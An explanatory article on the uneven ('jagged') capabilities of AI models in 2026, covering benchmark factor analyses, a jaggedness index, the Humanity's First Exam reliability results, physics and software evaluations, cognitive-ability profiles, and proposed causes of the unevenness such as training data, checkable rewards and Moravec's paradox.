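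Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about its own figures. It found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, but noted that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, and that some of its data cover models from 2019 to 2025.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that the model's release date predicts. The first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. (This is a different measure from the 79.4%, which is a share of all the variation.) The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. Model size has a similar influence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity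 in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard was largely a proxy for the number of adjustable values in each model.

Krakauer compared models from the same period instead. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% among seven models from the next six months, and to 64% among the four models released after that, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This looks like Spearman's law of diminishing returns in machines, but Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a change.

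The factor also looks weaker when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures only about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. A second component, which was only borderline significant, separated models good at operating software from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude were at one end and OpenAI's models were at the other, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

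Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component, which resemble the two views of *g* in people. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

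Some tests hardly follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists use these puzzles as a standard measure of people's on-the-spot reasoning. The models' scores correlated only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that the size of the general factor depends on which tests researchers include.

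### Correlated scores at different levels

Even a perfect general factor among models would not settle how they compare with people. Here are invented scores for three models and a human baseline:

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 5 |
| Model B | 50 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 35 |
| People | 60 | 95 |

The three models' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.997, and the first principal component accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the scores. Yet model C, the best at both tasks, scores 30 points above people on the first and 60 points below them on the second. If we extend the best-fit line, a model with a perfect 100 on the first task would still score only about 40 on the second.

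If every model scored 62 points higher on the second task, Model C would score 97 and be ahead of people on both tasks. The correlation would still be 0.997, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. Someone who knew only the correlation could not tell whether Model C was ahead of people on both tasks.

This is why the inference works better for people than for machines. When we expect a brilliant mathematician to be an above-average negotiator, "average" means the human average, because the correlation came from a sample of people. A correlation among models only supports predictions about how a model compares with the average model. Model C does much better than the average model on the second task, as its result on the first would suggest, but it still does far worse than people.

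The correlation also depends on who is in the sample. It is 0.997 for the models alone, but falls to 0.42 if we add the people in the table as a fourth test-taker.

### Putting people and models on one scale

In 2026 a group of researchers encountered this problem with real data. They built their own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and added nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models.

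An index of this kind gives every test-taker a single ability level and every benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score on each benchmark rises with ability. If a model is above a group of people on the scale, the index therefore predicts that it will beat them on every benchmark. This prediction follows from using a single scale, which can represent a model that leads on some benchmarks and trails on others only by treating the difference as error.

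The human scores did not fit a single scale. On ARC-AGI, the first of Chollet's series of abstract puzzle tests, science and engineering graduates scored 98%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single ranking can put people above the models on one test and below them on the other. The researchers could only produce a single scale by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed the tests on which people were most likely to outperform the models.

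They then gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The expected score on a benchmark became:

c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are positive weights for how much each ability counts on that benchmark. b is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score that guessing would earn. S is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. With four abilities, a model can be ahead of people on benchmarks that depend mostly on θ₁ and behind them on benchmarks that depend mostly on θ₂. This version was much better than the one-scale version at predicting scores the researchers had held back.

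The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on each most purely. These were the best models' positions in late August 2026:

| Axis | Typical tasks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Hard science and mathematics questions | Ahead of every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks with software | About level with skilled generalists |
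| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably ahead of average adults, behind experts |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because only older models took the tests |

The lead in science is less impressive than it looks. Every model since 2023 was ahead of the human groups on this axis, even those that could do little useful research. The researchers attribute the lead largely to recall across a wide range of subjects, which no individual expert can match.

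The positions are also rough. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones, and that expert groups are at least as good as less expert groups on every axis. The second assumption rules out some unevenness that people may have, such as a chemist being worse than the average adult at visual puzzles.

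Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still behind average adults on Fluid Intelligence but close to passing every human group on Agentic Capabilities. The data predate GPT-6 Astra's September results on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap on abstract puzzles has probably narrowed.

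## How uneven are the strongest AI systems of 2026?

The four-axis scale showed that the best models lead people in some areas and trail them in others, but it didn't measure how uneven they are. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning how far a system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to express it as a single number.

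### The jaggedness index

The calculation starts by putting every task on a common scale. For task i, subtract the average human score μᵢ from the model's score xᵢ, then divide by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the human scores:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, and a z-score of −1 means that it is one below. Morris and colleagues then clip the extremes. They choose a limit C, for example 3, and change any z-score above C to C and any below −C to −C. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores, written z′, across N tasks:

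J = √( Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² / N )

Here z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. The index is 0 for a model that is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind on every task. The highest possible value is C, which a model reaches if half of its scores are at C and the other half at −C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is the first of Chollet's puzzle tests.

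| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a partial lead because it is well above the human average in mathematics and well below it on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro has an uneven lead because it is above the human average on both tests but its index is still far from zero. This shows that a model can be jagged without falling below the human average on any listed task.

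The example compares the models with competition entrants on the mathematics test and with ordinary people on the puzzles. The entrants are much better at mathematics than most adults. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test, Gemini 3 Pro would probably have reached the limit of 3, raising its index from 0.91 to about 1.26.

The tests also have ceilings. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, giving it an index of 0.47. It would look somewhat jagged even though it had shown no weakness on either test.

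Clipping is a bigger problem for comparing systems far above the human level. Suppose one system has a z-score of 3 on every task, while another has 3 on half of the tasks and 30 on the rest. Both have an index of 0, but without clipping the second system's index would be 13.5. A falling index can therefore mean that a model's weaknesses are disappearing, or only that more of its strengths exceed the clipping limit.

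Morris and colleagues clip the scores because a task that people can barely do would otherwise produce enormous or infinite values. They accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a level of human performance, such as the 99th percentile. This would make the limit easier to interpret, but clipping would still hide how far a score exceeds it.

### Humanity's First Exam

Two tasks show little about the full range of a model's abilities. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

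The researchers, all at Google, chose the questions because models got them wrong. They began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI systems and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without specialist knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They wrote variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

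Four people attempted each original question, and the researchers discarded any that fewer than three solved. They then removed ambiguous and faulty questions. This left 136 families, each with one original question and three variants.

Each model attempted every question six times, without tools such as a web search or a calculator. From these attempts, the researchers estimated how often a model would succeed on a single try, and how often it would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The second figure measures reliability, or how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly. These are some of the results, in per cent:

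| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and procedures | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
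| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Small differences in accuracy become large under this stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind when all 16 must succeed.

The 16-attempt standard is severe because one wrong answer in the 24 attempts at a family cuts a model's score for that family from 100% to 33%. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six attempts, four attempts drawn at random from the six have only a one-in-three chance of all being correct.

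Models do seem to lack the ability to answer some questions, although Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. They base this on the top models getting at least one of 16 attempts right in nearly every family of questions. But a model can meet that standard by solving one question in a family and failing the other three every time. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but seldom failed the other three.

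Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). Some concentration of visual errors was to be expected, since 58% of the questions included a picture. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the AI models tested, sorted the errors by cause. A second AI judge put the share of visual errors at 72%. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by only one or had only a single wrong element.

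Longer reasoning improved vision scores only slightly. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its 16-attempt score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

### How people did on the same questions

Different kinds of question were hard for people and for models. People were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and procedures (76%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the rankings of human and model accuracy had a Spearman correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

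The figures for people cover all 315 original questions, while those for models cover only the 136 that passed the later checks, so we can compare the order of difficulty but not the percentages. The reversal is probably real, because the five models the researchers used to choose questions showed the same order on all 315.

The exam's single-attempt results suggest that most of the models tested do better than individual people, rather than that AI still fails at things anyone can do. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final exam, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that across the whole exam. The selection favoured people in two ways, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed and then discarded those that people had failed. Before the second step, human accuracy was 80.3%.

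People's mistakes were mostly slips. Three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, and three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. They worked alone with pen and paper, and each made only one attempt.

Nobody measured how often people would get all 16 attempts right. If each attempt independently had a 90.8% chance of success, the figure would be 0.908^16, or about 21%, which would put people far below the leading models. That assumption is unrealistic, because someone who understands a question will usually get it right again, and some questions are harder than others.

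The same assumption, that errors are independent, fails badly for the models. Claude Opus 5.5's single-attempt accuracy is 91.2%, almost the same as people's. If its errors were independent, its 16-attempt score would be about 23%, but it was 63%.

Another rough estimate of how people would do uses the results for each question. All four people solved 86 of the 136 original questions, and three of the four solved the other 50. If people always succeeded in the first group of families and had a 75% chance on each attempt in the second, they would pass about 64% of the time. This is still guesswork because four people are too few to show how hard a question is, and no one tested people on the variants.

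People answered the original question correctly on the first try 90.8% of the time. Getting all 16 attempts right includes getting that first one right, so people like these could not score above 90.8% on the 16-attempt standard, however consistent they were. That is slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the exam gives no evidence that an ordinary person working alone is more reliable than the best model.

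A group of people would do better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers kept an original question only if at least three out of four people solved it, so a majority vote would have been right on every original question that remained. The model failed about 2% of the exam's questions even with four attempts at each.

On the exam as a whole, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of the individuals who took it, although it almost certainly trails people on a few questions. Those questions may matter little in themselves, but they rule out superiority "in every single way" if that phrase covers tasks as small as reading one picture.

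### Physics calculations and long software tasks

GPT-6 Astra, which came fourth on Humanity's First Exam, had the best result a month earlier on a test of advanced physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The test consists of 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in many areas of theoretical physics. One problem is to find the width of the main disturbances at a given height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one of the problems in a day or less, while experts in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer.

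With web access and the ability to run its own programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average of about $2.30 each. It solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the other four models solved it either.

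No group of physicists took the test, so there is no measured human baseline. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of any individual across the whole set. Because the problems came from people who could already solve them, it is roughly level with the best specialist on each problem, though it was much faster and probably made fewer mistakes.

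The score also comes from a single run, and the problems extend known methods rather than require new ones. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems. They say that a physicist must also build theories, ask good questions and turn them into calculations, and that current models still need human experts to set directions.

Software is another strength. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in public models and becoming harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's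 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months, and the update shows some abilities still growing exponentially.

A model can be reliable only at tasks much shorter than its time horizon, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length. If it is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a horizon of 10 hours at 50% success shrinks to about 3 hours at 80% and about 9 minutes at 99%. The true decline may be steeper. For the best systems of late 2025, the horizon was just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about five to one instead of the three to one expected under a constant failure rate.

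The figures for late 2025 come from the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which appeared in February and described AI capabilities as jagged. It listed five things that most experts agreed AI could not do:

- carry out multi-day projects independently
- solve mathematics and science problems that need new insight
- write without false statements, with very high reliability
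- do useful physical work such as housework
- perform as well in languages with little online text as in English

The second of these is now out of date. By October, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The same report said that models struggled to count objects in pictures, and Humanity's First Exam found in November that they still made mistakes.

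Models' knowledge is uneven across cultures as well as languages. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Most Ethiopian adults would surely have done better on the questions about Ethiopia, though newer models may have improved.

### Judgement and office work

METR also set tasks that have no simple right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

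The grading task is better evidence of a human lead than the design task, because people did the same grading task as the models and did it better. The design task compares models with a standard set by specialists, and Newsroom America gives no success rate for human designers. Still, the models' useless designs contrast sharply with their rapid progress in programming.

In a similar comparison, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The same newsletter reported that the best models now win over 90% of their games at the basic level of *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game, though they had struggled to win at all six months earlier.

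These tests are small, and both organisations judged the results against their own needs. But in both sets of tests, the models had their clearest leads on problems with right or wrong answers, and they disappointed the judges on tasks that depend on deciding what is worth doing or how good something is.

### Household tasks

The widest gap is in physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). The paper's chart shows people at 100%, but this is an assumption, made because people do such tasks routinely. Even if the true figure for people were 90%, the robots would be far behind.

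Some robots can now follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar room, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The models that control them turn camera images and spoken or written commands into movements. The robots still cope badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events.

A robot can fail because of its hands or sensors as well as its control system, so the 12% figure doesn't measure intelligence alone. The figure hardly matters to a forecast about "anything digital", like Musk's in August 2026, but it is the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI surpasses people in every way.

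Margondai and colleagues list other areas in which people keep an advantage, including long projects, unfamiliar problems and knowing when they are wrong. Most of their evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since considerably weakened the case for a human advantage on unfamiliar problems.

### Profiles of cognitive abilities

All of these tests measure tasks, and one task can draw on several abilities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the abilities. They took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two AI models rate how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities and merged the other 16 into eight. Then they worked out which levels of ability would best explain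 which questions a system got right and wrong.

In Prunty and colleagues' model, success depends on the margin between a system's ability and the demand of the question. When a question needs several abilities, the smallest margin counts most, so a great strength does little to make up for a weakness in another required ability. Suppose a system is 3 units above the demand on one ability and 1 unit below it on another. An ordinary average gives a margin of +1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of success if nothing else affects the result. Their formula gives −0.3, which corresponds to 42%.

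They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, with these average results:

| Ability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
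| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Instrumental reasoning here concerns how actions and objects can serve a goal, and object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. All six systems had similar profiles, and scores varied more between abilities than between systems. Planning was an exception, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

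The profiles look very uneven, but they don't show how the systems compare with people. Prunty and colleagues did not profile any people, and a level of 4 in one ability is not equivalent to a level of 4 in another. If most adults scored 5 for factual knowledge and 0.2 for object permanence on the same scales, these systems would be slightly ahead on both. The six systems are also older and weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and most are small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano.

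Google DeepMind has proposed a method that would supply the missing human comparison. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions such as planning
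- problem solving
- social cognition

Researchers would give the same unpublished tests, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

With percentiles, as with clipped z-scores, a system that beats everyone in the sample by a little gets the same score as one that beats them by a lot. So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of imaginary systems.

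### Abilities without a good test

Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so a model's training data may include the answers.

This casts doubt on the high rating for social cognition in the profiles by Prunty and colleagues. It was among the highest they found, but they based that rating on existing benchmarks, and they warn that a model can pass a test of understanding other minds by recognising similar puzzles from its training data. A high score does not show that the model would understand a colleague who says one thing and means another.

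Prunty and colleagues had to drop two abilities, attention and prospective memory, because the two AI raters hardly agreed on how much of either a question needed. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as passing on a message when someone arrives. Creativity is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what counts as good work, especially when it is entirely new. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and suggest testing related abilities instead, such as producing many different ideas.

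There is no established test for taste in research either. Chandra and colleagues say that models asked for new physics problems focus on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They base this on their own experience and conversations, and accept that other researchers may have had different experiences. METR's test-design task is a first attempt to measure something similar. For most of these abilities, nobody has the evidence to say how far the best AI systems are ahead of or behind people.

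## Why are AI abilities uneven, and does progress even them out?

By late 2026 the best AI models could do a physicist's calculations, but they still miscounted objects in pictures, and robots failed at most housework. Researchers have proposed several causes for this unevenness. More than one may contribute, but they lead to different predictions about which weaknesses will disappear as models improve.

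### Uneven training data

A language model tends to be good at things that people have written about at length. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI abilities are uneven because of gaps in the training data. In their view, progress is fast where data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce.

Some data are scarce because few people have put them online, which may be why models knew so much less about everyday life in Ethiopia than in the United States. Mineault and colleagues are more concerned with abilities that leave few traces anywhere, which they call "cognitive dark matter" after the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. People usually notice their own mistakes silently, and they work out what a friend is feeling in conversations that never reach the internet. Text includes the results of this thinking but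 few of the steps that led to them.

For example, leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were asked to write a web app for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for a chessboard with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with illegal positions. In one, it was White's turn to move although Black was in check. A beginner programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the chess problems were valid.

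If this account is right, a weakness should last as long as data are scarce and shrink once someone supplies more. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people's eye movements, their brain activity and what they say when they think aloud during complex tasks, and training models on the results.

Thin training data explains weaknesses in vision less well. Training pictures are plentiful, and Mineault and colleagues reproduce a classification that puts visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered. Yet visual errors caused most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Perhaps the data is still thin in one respect, because few captions give details such as how many mugs in a picture are steaming. But if we call the data thin whenever a model does badly, no result could prove the explanation wrong. To test it, we need a measure of thinness that does not depend on the model's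 results.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put more weight on training by reward in his 2025 review of language models. According to Karpathy, abilities improve rapidly around tasks that developers can check automatically and remain uneven elsewhere. A developer can check a program by running it against tests, and a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the right one. An automatic checker can rate millions of attempts cheaply, so a model can practise for a long time against a score that is hard to raise without doing the task well. Advice and answers to research questions have no such checker, so people have to judge them, which is slow, and the judges often disagree.

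This fits METR's finding in November 2026 that models were improving rapidly at programming but produced useless designs for new tests of AI systems. It also suggests that benchmark scores will improve faster than the abilities they are meant to measure, because developers can create tasks like those in a benchmark and train on them. Karpathy himself drew this conclusion and wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks.

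Models still miscount the mugs in a picture, even though the count is easy to check, so checkability can't be the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that training by reward needs some successes to reinforce. If a model fails at every attempt, there is nothing to reward, and more practice of the same kind does not help.

On this account, progress will even out abilities to the extent that developers find ways to check more kinds of work. For example, if software could reliably score research questions, developers could train models to write them as they now train models to do algebra.

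### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they hardly notice the effort. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and make many mistakes. So a machine can beat most people at algebra without being especially good at it by any absolute standard, but it has to be superb at handling objects to beat them at clearing a table.

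Moravec's explanation is about people as much as machines. Human abilities are uneven too, so a machine that was equally good at everything, by some neutral engineering standard, would still look uneven compared with people.

The observation predicts that weaknesses in perception and movement will be the last to disappear, though it doesn't imply that they are permanent. Robots' failures at housework fit this prediction, and so do the results of Humanity's First Exam, where the kinds of question that people found easiest were often the hardest for models. But the age of an ability doesn't alone determine how hard it is for machines. People have always recognised faces, and machines are now very good at it too, probably because developers had huge collections of labelled photographs.

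The paradox may also be partly due to which tasks people talk about. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting the weather a month ahead is hard for both. People don't bring up these tasks because they don't seem paradoxical.

### Limited learning after training

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's internal numbers when training ends. After that, the model can use the text of the current conversation and any notes its software has saved, but correcting it does not change those numbers. Unlike a new employee, who makes fewer mistakes after a few weeks, a model will keep making the same mistake until someone improves its notes or releases a new version. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflected this limitation.

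If limited learning is an important cause of uneven abilities, models should fall furthest behind people in long jobs with many local peculiarities, such as running a particular office. Better memory should also improve performance on many tasks at once. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games provide some support for this. The model did far better when the setup preserved its reasoning between moves than when it could carry forward only its own notes. But these games are short compared with a job, so the results are weak evidence about learning over months.

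Limited learning also makes other weaknesses last longer. A person who finds that she has been misreading a kind of diagram can practise until she reads it correctly, but a deployed model will keep making the same mistake until its developer notices and fixes it.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

To generalise is to apply what you have learned to new cases. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* and similarly argues that when a person is good at one thing, we can often predict that they will be good at similar things, but that this doesn't work for AI.

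If Sutskever and Mitchell are right, poor generalisation underlies some of the other causes. A system that generalised well would need only a few examples, so a shortage of data would matter much less. Practice on checkable tasks would also do more to improve its performance on tasks that can't be checked.

One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, because the smaller kiwis count too. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Mitchell also describes a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 but much worse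 on later ones. This suggests that it had seen the earlier problems, or very similar ones, in training.

Both examples involve older models. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly reliable on the mathematics and procedures questions in Humanity's First Exam, even when their details changed. Rewording an elementary problem therefore rarely defeats the best models now. The scores don't show whether the models have become better at generalising or their developers have trained them on far more variations.

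Mitchell traces the problem to the way language models learn. People explore the world with their bodies, out of curiosity, and care what happens to them, while a language model learns to predict text that others have written. This difference is real, but we can't predict from it which tasks a model will fail at, or for how long. The more testable part of her claim is that a model trained to handle one kind of failure will still make closely related ones.

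### Gans's bridge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) worked out what would happen to the unevenness if developers simply used more data, more computing and larger models.

Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks whose answers the model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else. A short plank is stiff and safe, and a long one sags. Imagine a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is:

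0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tested each span once would give the engineer's figure, while people who use the model for tasks all along the bridge would experience the walker's. Someone who considers an average span of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure but reject it based on the walker's.

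Adding a pylon in the middle of every span halves the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, the engineer's average to 2.5 metres, and the walker's average to 3.4 metres. But the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on them.

The full model replaces metres with errors. Tasks lie along a line, and the correct answers follow a random walk, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The model guesses by drawing a straight line between the two nearest answers it knows. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is:

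d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at the pylons and reaches X/4 in the middle of the gap, so it peaks at 2 in the 8-metre gap and 0.5 in the 2-metre gap. After the doubling, the peaks are 1 and 0.25. Their difference has halved from 1.5 to 0.75, but their ratio is still four to one.

In Gans's general formula, the walker's average equals the engineer's average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 2 and 8 have a standard deviation of 3 and an average of 5, so CV is 0.6, and the walker's average is 5 × 1.36, or 6.8 as before. If the known tasks lie at random along the line, CV is 1 however many there are, so the walker's average stays at twice the engineer's even after scaling up.

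### Absolute and relative weaknesses

Whether AI will surpass people in every way depends more on the absolute size of its weaknesses than on their relative size. Gans's model contains no people, but we can add some. Suppose people do as well everywhere as a model with 5-metre spans would. The original bridge does better than people on its 2-metre spans and worse on its 8-metre spans, so it has a partial lead. After the doubling, its spans are 1 and 4 metres, and on average it beats people on both. Its partial lead has become an uneven lead, although its relative unevenness has not changed.

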